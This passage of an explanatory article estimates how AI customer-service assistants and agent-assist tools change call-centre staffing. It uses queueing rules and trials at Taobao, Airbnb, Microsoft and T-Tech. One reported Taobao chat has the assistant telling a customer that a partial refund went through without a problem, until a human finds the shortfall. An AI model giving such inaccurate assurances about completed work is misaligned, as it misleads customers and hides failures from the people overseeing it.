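How far the results carry over to assistants is uncertain. Unlike a web page, an assistant can answer a confused customer's next question, such as what a line on a claim statement means. Some of the ambiguous questions that drove up calls at the insurer would probably now be resolved in the chat. But an assistant is also easier to use than a 2006 bank website, so it may attract more questions. The small fall in support cases on Salesforce's help site is consistent with a large increase in questions.

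Customers now have AI tools of their own. Someone who would once have let a small wrong charge go can have a chatbot write the complaint in seconds, and software that operates a browser can follow up repeatedly. These tools could add contacts about problems that people used to drop. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many, so a planner can only test how sensitive the saving is to V.

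### From minutes to people

Staffing falls almost in proportion to working time, but not quite, because of the slack a centre keeps for busy moments. The square-root staffing rule is a standard way to estimate that slack:

staff = load + β√load

Load here means the number of human agents who would be busy on average if nobody had to wait. A centre that receives 750 contacts an hour at eight minutes each has 6,000 minutes of work an hour, which is a load of 100. The square root appears because random arrivals make the number of contacts in progress vary by about the square root of the load. With an average of 100 in progress, the number typically varies by about ten either way.

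In large centres, the chance that a customer has to wait depends only on the factor β, according to a formula in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017). At β = 1, that chance is about 22%, and the rule reduces to load plus the square root of load, so a load of 100 needs 110 people.

If the assistant cuts the load by 26.4%, to 73.6, the square root of the load is 8.6 and the centre needs about 82 people, 25% fewer than before, for the same chance of waiting. Staffing falls almost as much as the load because the slack, which falls by only 14%, from 10 people to 8.6, is a small part of the total.

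The loss is slightly larger in small centres. With a load of 10, the same cut reduces staffing from 13.2 to 10.1 people, or 23.5%, compared with 26% for a load of 1,000. At the smaller size, rounding to whole people affects the result more than the rule does. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016), which applies the rule to services whose customers return, reports that it works well even at modest sizes.

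Queueing therefore explains very little of the gap between a high containment rate and a small staff reduction. In the worked example, containing 39% of contacts cut working time by 26%, because of repeat contacts and longer handling times. The staff reduction was only about one percentage point smaller than that.

The rule depends on the centre knowing its load. In the first months after a launch, managers have to guess how many customers the assistant will escalate, and a software change can suddenly alter the number. A cautious manager will keep more than 82 people until the escalation rate settles. The load can also jump when the assistant breaks down, because all the contacts it was resolving go to agents at once. A firm that wants to cover an outage with people would need to keep most of the original 110.

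### What happens to the saved time

A fall in working time doesn't save money by itself. If the centre keeps all 110 people on a load of 73.6, they are busy 67% of the time, down from 91%. Campbell and Frei made the same point about the bank, which would save money from online banking only if it cut the resources that customers had stopped using.

The least visible way to cut staff is to leave vacancies unfilled. If the firm employs two people for each one on duty, its payroll has to fall by about 56 people, from 220 to 164. At the average turnover in MaxContact's UK survey, a complete hiring freeze would achieve that in roughly ten months. A firm that wants the saving sooner, or whose employees rarely quit, has to dismiss staff.

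The firm can also use the saved time to reduce waiting. Keeping 90 people on duty when 82 would be enough cuts a customer's chance of waiting from about 22% to about 3%. This uses less than a third of the saving and may appeal to a centre known for long queues. Shorter waits can then bring back customers who had stopped phoning because of the queues, which raises V again.

A firm could also let its human agents have longer conversations. If the firm in the worked example kept its total working time at 800,000 minutes, human agents could spend about 12 minutes on each remaining contact, compared with 8.8 after the assistant was introduced and 8 before. This makes sense where a human agent who persists can solve the problem without passing it to a more expensive specialist, as in some of the cases Dada and colleagues computed.

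At the other extreme, when training the chatbot is cheap and wages are medium or high, the most profitable design in their model has no first-line human agents. The chatbot takes every request, solves 83% to 90% of them and sends the rest to specialists. When the journal accepted the paper in January 2025, the researchers considered this realistic for a large electronics retailer but thought most services would face higher training costs. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, which moves more firms towards low training costs.

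Finally, a growing firm can use the saving to avoid hiring. If growth in the firm's ordinary business raises every kind of contact by 36%, the original 800,000 minutes of human work are still enough to handle them. Headcount then stays flat, although the firm would have hired more people without the assistant.

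## What happened when AI answered customers in controlled tests?

Measuring two of the numbers in the staffing formula, the extra repeat contacts and the extra time on failed chats, requires a comparison group that has no assistant. Several firms have run such comparisons since 2023. The most detailed published one is Alibaba's August 2024 trial on Taobao. That assistant was far weaker than current ones, but Wang and colleagues tracked individual chats closely enough to see where human agents spent their time.

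### The Taobao experiment

Alibaba randomly split 647 of Taobao's human agents into two groups by employee number. For the first two weeks of August, all of them answered their own chats, which gave a baseline. From 15 to 31 August, an AI assistant opened the standard chats of 302 agents, while the other 345 kept answering their own. The data cover 680,676 chats. Alibaba gave the assistant to everybody on 1 September, so the comparison ends after 17 days.

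Taobao's software labelled each incoming chat in both groups as standard or non-standard, and only 5.8% were standard. More than half of the standard chats that the assistant opened were about payments, which made up about 7% of all Taobao chats. After-sales problems, the platform's largest category at 47% of chats, made up about one in eight of the standard chats that the assistant opened.

The assistant worked out the problem from the order data and earlier chats, asked clarifying questions, and then followed the human agents' decision trees. The human agent assigned to each chat could watch it on a separate screen. Because nobody can watch every chat closely, one monitoring program also looked for signs of frustration in the customer's messages, and another checked whether the request had drifted beyond what the assistant could handle. Either program could transfer the chat to the human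 agent.

(Alibaba tested AI suggestions to human agents separately, in an experiment reported by Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*.)

### Faster chats and lower ratings

The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the two halves of the month.

| Effect of the assistant | All chats | Standard chats (5.8%) | Other chats (94.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −3.2% | −16.8% | −1.8% |
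| Repeat contact within seven days | +0.3 points (not significant) | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Customer rating, out of five | +0.055 (not significant) | −0.412 | +0.091 |

(Wang and colleagues estimate changes in the logarithm of duration and quote them as percentages. This makes little difference for small changes, but the 16.8% is really a fall of about 15.5%.)

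Chats became a little faster overall, and customers came back about as often as before. Across the whole platform, the repeat-contact rate probably changed by somewhere between a fall of half a percentage point and a rise of one point, on a base of 43%.

The estimate for the standard chats is much less precise, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. When the researchers reran the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The assistant may therefore have caused a few extra repeat contacts among the chats it took, though too few to affect the total.

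The fall in ratings on standard chats is large for a five-point scale with an average of 3.57. Only 17% of chats received a rating, but that share was about the same in both groups, so a change in who left ratings probably doesn't explain the drop.

Chats that didn't involve the assistant also got slightly shorter and received better ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to human agents' attention being less divided. A Taobao human agent typically has three chats open at once and switches between them. Human agents with the assistant switched away from a non-standard chat less often, and spent about six seconds less on other chats while that chat was open.

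Because non-standard chats make up almost the whole workload, this small gain accounts for more than half of the overall speed-up, by a rough calculation. Multiplying each reduction by its share of chats gives about 1.7 percentage points from the non-standard chats, which the assistant had no part in, and 1 point from the standard ones. Human agents apparently used some of the attention that the assistant freed to serve other customers better, which is one way a firm can use up a saving without employing fewer people.

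### Four ways a chat could end

The average for standard chats combines very different outcomes. Some customers got an answer in half the usual time, while others argued with the assistant and then had to wait for a person. To separate these outcomes, the researchers matched 11,069 chats the assistant opened with similar chats that human agents in the other group handled alone. They matched on twelve characteristics, including the topic, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the human agent's record before the experiment.

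| How the assistant's chat ended | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the monitor found a request beyond the assistant's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: the monitor found frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Human takeover: the human agent stepped in before any alert | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
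| No escalation: the assistant finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The durations in this table are converted from the logarithms. The difference is large here, since the paper gives the last one as 64.6%.

**Technical escalations** were the most common outcome. In an example chat from the paper's appendix, a customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of only 598. After a few exchanges, the assistant replied that the refund had gone through without a problem. The human agent who took over found a service fee that the customer hadn't included in the refund request, and sent the rest of the money. Technical escalations took about a fifth longer than if a human agent had answered from the start, but customers rated them just as highly and came back no more often.

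**Emotional escalations** had the worst results. They took 50% longer, customers rated them almost a point lower, and more of those customers contacted support again. They were rare, at about one in 200 Taobao chats, but the same failure rate would matter a great deal at a firm whose assistant handled most of its contacts.

**Human takeovers** happened when a human agent noticed trouble before the monitors did. They added the least time of the three kinds of escalation. Weak evidence suggests that repeat contacts fell, but ratings dropped by half a point.

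When the assistant finished a chat without escalation, the chat took about half the usual time and the customer was no more likely to come back. The extra return rate, r, in the staffing formula was therefore close to zero for these chats, compared with the 15% assumed in the worked example. Customers still gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues think the assistant's style of communication is the likely reason, since there was no evidence from repeat contacts that it solved fewer problems.

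The assistant therefore did its share of the work fairly well, but that share was tiny. Standard chats made up 5.8% of the total, and the assistant finished 35% of them, or about 2% of all chats. These were also easy. Nearly three quarters were about payments, only 3% were about after-sales problems, and the customer's first message averaged eight words, compared with 13 in the technical escalations.

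The four comparisons are less reliable than the overall results because they depend on matching. Alibaba randomised which human agents had the assistant, but not how each chat ended. An emotional escalation is by definition a chat that went badly, while the chat it is matched with started the same way but may have gone well. Some customers in emotional escalations would have become angry with a human agent too. The matching therefore probably exaggerates the harm in emotional escalations and the time saved in chats that ended without one.

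Averaging the four effects, weighted by their shares, gives a rough check against the randomised comparison. On this average, ratings fall by 0.45 points, close to the randomised 0.41, but duration falls by 9%, compared with about 15%. The matched figures are good enough to rank the four outcomes, but individual numbers could be off by several points.

### Why late takeovers failed

The researchers wanted to know why human agents could rescue a chat after a technical failure but not one with an angry customer, so they looked at what the agents did after taking over.

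| After the takeover | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the human agent sent | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Average delay before each reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Human agent's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Chats in which the human agent took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |

Human agents put less effort into emotional escalations than into other chats. They wrote fewer messages, asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, based on a language model's scoring of the transcripts. Two research assistants scored 500 of the chats by hand, and their scores mostly matched the model's. The agents showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

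Wang and colleagues explain this with learned helplessness, a psychological theory that people stop trying once they believe effort makes no difference. The frustration monitor tended to raise its alert late in a chat, after several useless exchanges, and a human agent who saw that history may have concluded that the customer was lost. Technical escalations and human takeovers came much earlier, while customers were only mildly annoyed, and agents worked about equally hard in both. The researchers conclude that the timing of a takeover matters more than whether a person or a program triggers it.

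This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a late takeover from the effect of the customer's anger, because the frustration monitor only acts once a customer is frustrated. To test the timing, Alibaba would have to randomly vary the monitor's sensitivity, so that some customers reached a person after the first sign of annoyance and others after the third.

Pay may also have contributed. Taobao paid a quality bonus on non-standard chats, but it paid for standard chats by volume, whoever resolved them. A human agent who spent ten minutes winning back an angry customer in a standard chat earned the same for it as one who closed the chat quickly. These pay rules applied to every kind of takeover, so they can't explain the difference by themselves, but they may have made it easier for agents to give up on the hardest cases.

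Earlier takeovers would also use more staff time, because a more sensitive monitor would hand human agents some chats that the assistant was about to finish. The extra time might be worth it if it prevented repeat contacts, since customers in emotional escalations came back more often.

The firm also has to decide who steps in when the assistant struggles. Specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend all day with customers the assistant had already annoyed. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, doubts that many people would want this job, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. She suggests giving such workers extra training, incentives and recognition. Workers who supervise the assistant while answering their own chats, as on Taobao, keep their skills, and their other customers benefit, but the workers may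 notice an angry customer too late.

### How much staff time did Taobao save?

The main result was that chats were 3.2% shorter, but the saving in labour could be smaller or larger than that because agents had several chats open at once. The average Taobao chat lasted 462 seconds, and the human agent was active in it for only 248.

The escalated chats lasted longer than ordinary chats, which suggests extra work. But the human agent sent only nine or ten messages after taking over from the assistant, compared with about 14 in an average Taobao chat, so agents may well have spent less time on these chats than they would have spent answering them from the start. However, standard chats are probably shorter than average anyway, and the researchers didn't report how long human agents spent watching the assistant. The extra human time on a failed chat, d in the formula, is therefore unknown for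 Taobao, and so is the point at which the assistant broke even.

The experiment could not have detected a change in headcount either, because Alibaba fixed the number of human agents in each group before the test began. Each agent also had about as many chats open at once as before, counting those they only supervised. Even if the full 3.2% had become free staff time, Taobao could have done the same work with only about three fewer people per hundred.

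Lu told the Tuck School that firms are "far from being able to automate customer service completely". That is a reasonable conclusion from a system that finished 2% of chats, but the result is more than two years old, and firms testing assistants in 2026 have reported that they finish a much higher share.

### When the escalation rate falls but the handoffs don't

Most firms run less detailed experiments than Alibaba's, comparing two versions of an assistant by how often each one escalates. A test at Airbnb in early 2026 shows why this comparison can mislead.

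Airbnb's assistant has millions of conversations a month with guests and hosts. In the old version, a single model decided what to do and wrote the reply. In the new one, a large model decides what to do, including whether to transfer the customer to a person, and a smaller model writes the reply. The test compared the two versions, so it measures only the effect of the new design.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, counted two kinds of reply, those that route a customer to a person on request and those that offer to connect the customer to one. The early stage of the test had about 1,300 users in each group.

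| Airbnb test, early stage | Old version | New version | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that transfer a customer who asked for a person | 5.60% | 3.08% | −45% |
| Replies that offer a person | 9.56% | 2.49% | −74% |
| Actual handoffs to people | 8.56% | 8.20% | −4% |

Airbnb's human agents received almost as many customers with the new version of the assistant as before, even though escalations fell by about half when measured only by the assistant's replies.

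The two measures can differ for several reasons. The old type of system could write that a human agent would help without having decided to transfer anyone, so some of its offers did not lead to a transfer. Customers can also ask for a person at any point, whether or not the assistant suggests it. Airbnb's software sends safety-related conversations straight to people, bypassing the model, so the transfer replies in the table don't include those handoffs.

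Zhao and colleagues reasonably take the steady handoffs as reassurance that the new version isn't keeping customers from reaching a person when they need one. But the steady handoffs also mean that the large fall in escalation replies had little or no effect on the queue for human agents at this stage.

The early stage had so few users that a real change in handoffs of up to about two points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The share of customers who solved their problem without a person also appeared to rise by 5.1 points, with a plausible range from −2 to +12. In the full test, which ran until mid-April with about 139,000 sessions in each group, that rise was only about 1.8 points, and a combined measure of escalation fell by about 1.7 points. Even if all those additional customers would otherwise have reached a human agent, the new version would have avoided only about 18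 human contacts per 1,000 sessions. That is a useful gain from a redesign that kept the same class of model, but it is much smaller than the change in replies suggested.

Microsoft ran one of the first randomised tests of a language-model assistant in 2023, and it also relied on the escalation rate. The company's own software developers used a support bot when they couldn't log in or needed access to something. In *AI Revolution on Chat Bot*, Peng, Swiatek and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each session to the old bot or a new one. Users of the old bot clicked through a flowchart to find a document. The new bot, based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, answered questions from the same documents.

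In the 1,413 sessions where people used the bot, 17.1% of those with the old version escalated to an engineer, compared with 7.9% of those with the new one. Microsoft randomised sessions rather than people, so a returning developer might have used both versions. The researchers therefore also compared first sessions alone, for a period when they could identify users. The gap was wider, with 20.4% escalating on the old version and 6.3% on the new one.

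The new bot saved engineers little time, although the relative reduction in escalations is impressive. If it had escalated as often as the old one, engineers would have received about 77 more cases over five months, or about 13 hours of work at the ten minutes Microsoft allowed for each case. The test also didn't measure whether the bot solved the developers' problems.

### Tests that measured human agents' time

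The most useful tests for the staffing question come from T-Tech, whose researchers measured human agents' time per customer. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reports three such tests, all of which randomised customers.

Their system first learned to copy human agents from records of what they clicked and typed. It then suggested next steps, which the agents accepted or corrected. The researchers used those decisions to train a second model, the critic, to estimate whether a human agent would approve a step. When the critic is confident enough, the system takes the step itself, for example by sending a message or closing the chat. Otherwise it passes the case to a human agent, who continues from the same screen. One person can therefore look after several conversations.

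| Comparison group | Customers per group | Days | Human time per customer, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agents only | 15,500 | 7 | 227 → 139 seconds | −39% |
| Scripted chatbot, then human agents | 77,000 | 32 | 125 → 105 seconds | −16% |
| Same system, but a person confirms the end of each case | 17,000 | 7 | 188 → 150 seconds | −20% |

(The paper gives the last change as 25%, but the times it reports imply 20%.)

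The comparison group in the first row had no automated help in the chat, so that row gives the closest estimate of automation's total savings. The system completed 45% of sessions without a human agent. Agents' time fell by 39% rather than 45% because the sessions they still handled took about 11% longer on average than those in the comparison group. Evaluators who scored a sample of chats without knowing who had handled them found no significant difference in quality.

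A large centre could turn most of that saving into fewer people on duty. By the square-root rule, a centre that needs 110 people would need about 69 after a 39% cut in load, or 37% fewer. This assumes the system works equally well on every kind of problem, which T-Tech's engineers don't claim. They keep it in suggestion mode for rare topics where it has too little data.

The saving falls to 16% when the comparison is with a scripted chatbot. The researchers ran the tests separately, and the mix of customers may have differed, so the first two rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, human time per customer was 125 seconds with the old chatbot and 227 seconds without one, so a firm with a decent scripted bot probably already has part of the saving.

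In the third test, having a human agent confirm the end of each case took 38 seconds per customer, a fifth of all human time. On Taobao, a human supervised every one of the assistant's chats, but nobody reported how much time this took. T-Tech's result suggests that it could have been substantial. A firm that keeps a person in every conversation for safety should expect to save less than its containment rate implies.

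The later T-Tech test, of the referral-programme assistant, found a saving of 30.4%, almost twice that in the scripted-bot test above. The new assistant closed more conversations than the old scripted bot, and fewer customers came back within 48 hours (28.9%, compared with 34.1%). So r was negative, at least in comparison with a scripted bot.

T-Tech's reviewers also found errors in fewer of the new assistant's conversations, 9.3% compared with 25.9% for the old bot. In a separate check of 722 conversation segments, 0.7% contained a critical error.

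Stoianov and colleagues achieved this even though their assistant could only look things up and had to pass any request that needed more to a person. They also checked 2,760 old replies by human agents, and could confirm only about three quarters of the facts in them from the documents and customer records available to the assistant. About half of the unconfirmed facts concerned missing or incomplete customer records. A better model can't fill such gaps by itself, but a firm can fill some of them by connecting more systems and writing down more of its rules, as T-Tech did.

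Taobao's assistant finished 35% of the chats it opened, whereas T-Tech's referral assistant closed 80.8%. Better models probably explain part of the gap, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because T-Tech's assistant handled only conversations about customers' bonuses for inviting friends, and even the old bot had closed most of those. The earlier T-Tech system shows that a firm doesn't always need the best model. It ran on a fairly small one from 2024, with seven billion parameters (a measure of model size), which the researchers had trained on the company's own procedures.

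### What the tests could not pick up

Employees of the firms involved wrote up the T-Tech, Airbnb and Microsoft tests. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a firm whose assistant increased the workload has little reason to publish, so published results are probably better than those of a typical test.

None of the tests tracked the firm's staffing. Borovkov and colleagues write that T-Tech built its system to serve a growing number of customers, not to cut staff. If so, human agents' time per customer could fall by 39% while the number of agents stayed the same or rose. Stoianov and colleagues say they didn't assess longer-term effects on employment or workload.

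Three of the four T-Tech tests also lasted only about a week, which leaves little time for customers to change their habits. Customers may phone next time or demand a person straight away after a bad experience with an assistant, or start using it for questions they used to save up or drop if the experience was good.

In *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, a 2020 working paper, Wang, Huang and colleagues studied how customers adapted to an older technology. A large telecommunications company had replaced its phone menu with a system that understood speech. The researchers treated this as a natural experiment because the company had made the change for its own reasons. Calls became longer and complaints fell. Customers did not ask for human agents significantly more often overall, but they did when the system misheard them.

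A later analysis of the same change found that demand for human agents rose only temporarily, while the fall in complaints lasted. Customers with complex requests seemed to learn from earlier calls how to use the system, and complained less as they did. A one-week test at the start would have detected the rise in demand but not that it was temporary. A short test could also make an assistant look better than it is, if customers find it amusing at first but tiresome by the third contact. A firm using a test to plan next year's staffing should therefore keep its comparison group for several months.

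## Do AI tools for human agents reduce the number needed?

An agent-assist tool can lower only h, the handling time in the staffing formula, because a human agent still handles every contact. It saves less time per contact than an assistant that handles the contact alone, but it can save time on every contact that reaches a person, including the hard ones that an assistant would escalate.

### What the tool does during a chat

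Alibaba tested an agent-assist tool on Taobao in early 2024, a few months before the trial in which an assistant answered customers directly. The tool worked mainly at the start of a chat. When a customer asked about an exchange, for example, the human agent saw one line of text identifying the problem and another proposing a next step, such as speeding up the exchange. The agent could send the text with one click, edit it first, or write a different reply.

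Other tools suggest replies throughout the conversation, with links to the firm's internal documents, or search those documents for an answer when the agent asks a question. The agent has to read each suggestion or answer and decide whether it is right, which takes some of the time that the tool saves.

### A 15% gain in technical support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 human agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company's small-business customers. Chats took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. Nearly nine in ten agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, and many worked for outsourcers. The AI tool ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which the tool's vendor had trained further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

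The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Two vendor employees ran all the training sessions, and the budget capped the number of users, so people on the same team got the tool at different times. The researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences, with agents who didn't have the tool as the comparison group.

| Measure | Average before the tool | Change with the tool |
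|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes (8.5%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Customers' willingness to recommend the agent (net promoter score) | 80 | No real change |
| Chats in which the customer asks for a manager | About 6% | Almost 25% fewer |

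Shorter chats explain only part of the increase in output. Agents also handled more chats at once, about 1.8 on average compared with 1.7 before, based on the table. This accounts for over a third of the gain, so a manager who tracked only chat length would underestimate the tool's effect.

Managers decided who got the tool first and tended to pick agents who were already more productive. The comparison removes lasting differences between agents, but it could still be biased if managers chose those who were about to improve. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the date when an agent's team first got access, which depends less on the individual, and found almost the same effects on speed. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents also gave similar results, although the researchers had no records for its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all other agents.

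Gains varied widely around the 15% average. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and slightly lower resolution rates and customer satisfaction. New agents with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour after two months, a rate that took those without it eight to ten months to reach.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the habits of the best agents, and some evidence suggests that other agents learned them. When the software failed for a few minutes or hours, agents who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The estimates are noisy because failures were rare. If the result holds, a centre would need far fewer spare staff to cover an afternoon without its agent-assist tool than an afternoon without its customer-facing chatbot.

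### About 1% at Alibaba

Alibaba's trial had a stronger design because the company randomly chose which agents received the tool. Ni and colleagues, in the November 2026 version of their paper, report on 5,940 Taobao agents with less than a year in the job. Of these, 2,895 had the tool from 23 January to 19 February 2024, while the rest worked without it.

Agents with access to the tool identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but their chats became only 1.1% shorter, a saving of about five seconds on an average chat of 466 seconds. Ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within three days stayed at about 38%.

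The gain at Taobao was much smaller than at the software company, probably because the work was different. Diagnosis was most of the job at the software company, but identifying the problem took only 36 seconds of a typical Taobao chat. Taobao's agents then followed standard procedures with a library of ready-made replies, so the tool could save little time. Inexperience doesn't explain the smaller gain, because Taobao's agents were all fairly new, and new agents gained the most at the software company.

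Repeat contacts didn't fall. Ni and colleagues think this is because Alibaba's rules on what agents could do for customers stayed the same. An agent who finds out sooner that a refund is stuck still can't release it without the authority to do so.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

On an average day, an agent with access to the tool used its suggestions in 29% of chats. About 18% of these agents never used them, and 6% used them in every chat. The researchers therefore report two effects.

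| Outcome | Effect of having access | Estimated effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Chat duration | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of five | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of raters who gave one or two stars | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | No change | No change |

The effect of access is the difference between the two randomised groups, including agents who never used the tool, so it doesn't measure how much the tool helps when an agent uses it. Comparing chats with and without a suggestion wouldn't measure this either, because agents with lower ratings and longer chats used the tool more, which would make it look less helpful than it is.

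Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of using the tool by dividing the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused. Access raised the share of chats with a suggestion by about 25 percentage points. If that increase shortens chats by 1.1%, using the tool in every chat should shorten them by roughly four times as much. The method assumes that access has no effect on agents who don't use the tool. Ni and colleagues found no significant change in results for agents who never used a suggestion.

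A manager planning staff numbers should start with the effect of access, since that is what a firm gets by turning the tool on. The effect of use shows what more training or encouragement might add, but it is probably too optimistic as a target, because agents used suggestions more often when the tool had classified the problem correctly. If a firm required suggestions in every chat, agents would also use more of the bad ones. Even the 4.1% is far below the gain at the software company.

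### Did the best agents get worse?

To compare agents by skill, Ni and colleagues sorted them into fifths by their customer ratings in the month before the trial. The table gives the effects of access.

| Fifth, by earlier ratings | Chats in which agents used a suggestion | Chat duration | Customer rating | Repeat contact within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39% | −5.7% | +0.81 | No change |
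| Second | 25% | −1.6% (not significant) | +0.19 | No change |
| Middle | 22% | −2.3% | +0.08 | No change |
| Fourth | 18% | No change | No change | No change |
| Highest | 18% | +1.3% (not significant) | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

The researchers attribute the decline among top agents to the tool disrupting how they juggled chats. With the tool, these agents spent more time away in other conversations and replied more slowly later in the chat. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes, which suggests that agents were closing chats too early or losing track of them.

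But some of this pattern may be an artefact of sorting agents by last month's ratings. Very high and very low ratings are partly luck, so they tend to move towards the average the next month, even without a new tool. The regression behind the table has no separate term for this drift in each fifth. Among agents with the tool, ratings rose from 2.18 to 2.98 in the lowest fifth and fell from 4.01 to 3.85 in the highest. Drift would produce changes in the same directions, so the true gains at the bottom and losses at the top are probably smaller than the table suggests.

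The software-company study found a similar but milder pattern, and its tests for drift showed little sign of it. I therefore consider the lack of benefit for top agents well supported, and harm to them plausible but uncertain.

### Faster replies and faster searches

Other studies have measured speed in ways that are less informative about staffing. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) studied over 250,000 conversations at a company that, at randomly chosen times during 2021, gave its 138 chat agents a tool that suggested replies. According to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary of the research from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, agents with the tool answered each message 22% faster and with more empathy. They also sent more messages, so their working time per chat may have fallen by much less than 22%.

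New agents again gained the most, and the tool helped them about as much as nearly five months of experience. It did little for customers who repeatedly complained about problems such as late deliveries, which a better-worded reply doesn't fix. Customers whom a chatbot had just failed sometimes suspected that a very quick human agent was another bot, and their mood improved when the agent took longer to answer.

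Comcast, the US cable company, ran an early pilot of a search tool with hundreds of chat agents in late 2023. *Ask Me Anything* (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent could type a question and get a short answer with links to the internal documents behind it. Over a month, chats in which agents used the tool took about 10% less handling time than chats in which they used the old search. This figure covers only chats in which agents searched, so if they did so in a third of their chats, the centre's total handling time would fall by about 3%.

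Comcast then gave the tool to all of its thousands of chat agents. In early 2024, it ran a randomised test of a better method for ranking the search results. With the new method, the tool left 12% fewer questions unanswered and agents rated its answers more highly, but handling time and escalations did not change significantly. Better answers don't always save time, at least when the old ones were adequate for most chats.

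### When the tool takes the step itself

The 39% cut in human agents' time at T-Tech is much larger than any of these gains. But most of it came from sessions the system completed without a human agent, so it doesn't measure what suggestions alone can achieve.

In the earlier stage, when the system only suggested steps, T-Tech's agents were less willing to hand over messages to customers than other parts of the work. Over one week, they accepted 92% of the suggested transfers to a colleague, 87% of the suggested clicks and 85% of the suggestions to close a chat, but only 51% of the suggested messages.

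Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 suggestions that agents had rejected. They estimate that 43% contained a real mistake, such as closing a chat before finishing a required step, and that another 37% were acceptable, but the agent preferred softer wording or wanted to make an optional check first. Agents therefore spend part of their correction time on changes the customer may not need.

Agents' responses also helped train the system to act alone, so a firm can use an agent-assist tool to prepare for automation. In that case, the larger effect on staffing comes later, when people stop approving each step.

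### From output per hour to people

If the number of contacts stays the same, 15% more output per hour means about 13% fewer hours, because 1 divided by 1.15 is 0.87. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get 12% from a similar rough calculation.

In the example centre, the load would fall from 100 to 87. By the square-root rule, the centre would need about 96 people on duty instead of 110, and about 192 on the payroll instead of 220. With the 1.1% gain from access at Alibaba, the payroll would fall by only about two people. The result therefore depends more on the kind of work than on the precise staffing rule.

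A firm can also use both kinds of AI. The assistant in the earlier worked example reduced human work by 26%. If an agent-assist tool then raised output by 15% on the contacts that still reached people, the total saving would be about 36%. A 15% gain is plausible even though those contacts are harder. At the software company, the tool shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest.

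None of these studies measured whether a firm employed fewer people as a result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the software company's overall demand for labour. If jobs were lost, many would have been at outsourcers and so would not have appeared in the company's own headcount. Alibaba fixed its two groups before the trial and gave the tool to everybody the day after it ended. Rome and colleagues valued Comcast's time saving at millions of dollars a year but did not convert it into a number of jobs.

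### Other uses of the saved time

Performance targets partly determine who benefits from the extra output. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses, often for meeting targets such as chats per hour, made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. They thought the tool might have raised bonuses at first, but said firms commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. Once the targets rise, managers can plan for fewer people on each shift.

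A firm could also use the gain to shorten its queues or absorb growth, as it could with the time an assistant saves. If the example centre kept 103 people on duty, halfway between 96 and 110, the chance that a customer had to wait would fall from about 22% to about 5%. If its contacts instead rose by 7% a year, the growth would use up the 15% gain in about two years, with no change in headcount.

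The tool may have reduced staff turnover, but the evidence is weaker than for output. Among agents with less than six months' experience at the software company, about 25% of those without the tool left, and the rate was about 10 percentage points lower among those who had it. A person leaves only once, so the researchers couldn't compare each agent's behaviour before and after getting the tool, and managers may have given it to people they expected to stay.

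If the effect is real, it reduces staffing needs slightly. At the average turnover in the MaxContact survey, the example centre hires about 69 people a year. If each trains for a month, about six people on the payroll at any time are not yet answering customers. Cutting turnover by 40% would free about two of those posts.

But if the tool lowers turnover, it also makes it harder to cut staff without layoffs. With a hiring freeze, the centre could lose 28 people in about five months at that average rate, or about eight months if turnover fell by 40%. A manager who wanted the saving sooner would have to dismiss people.

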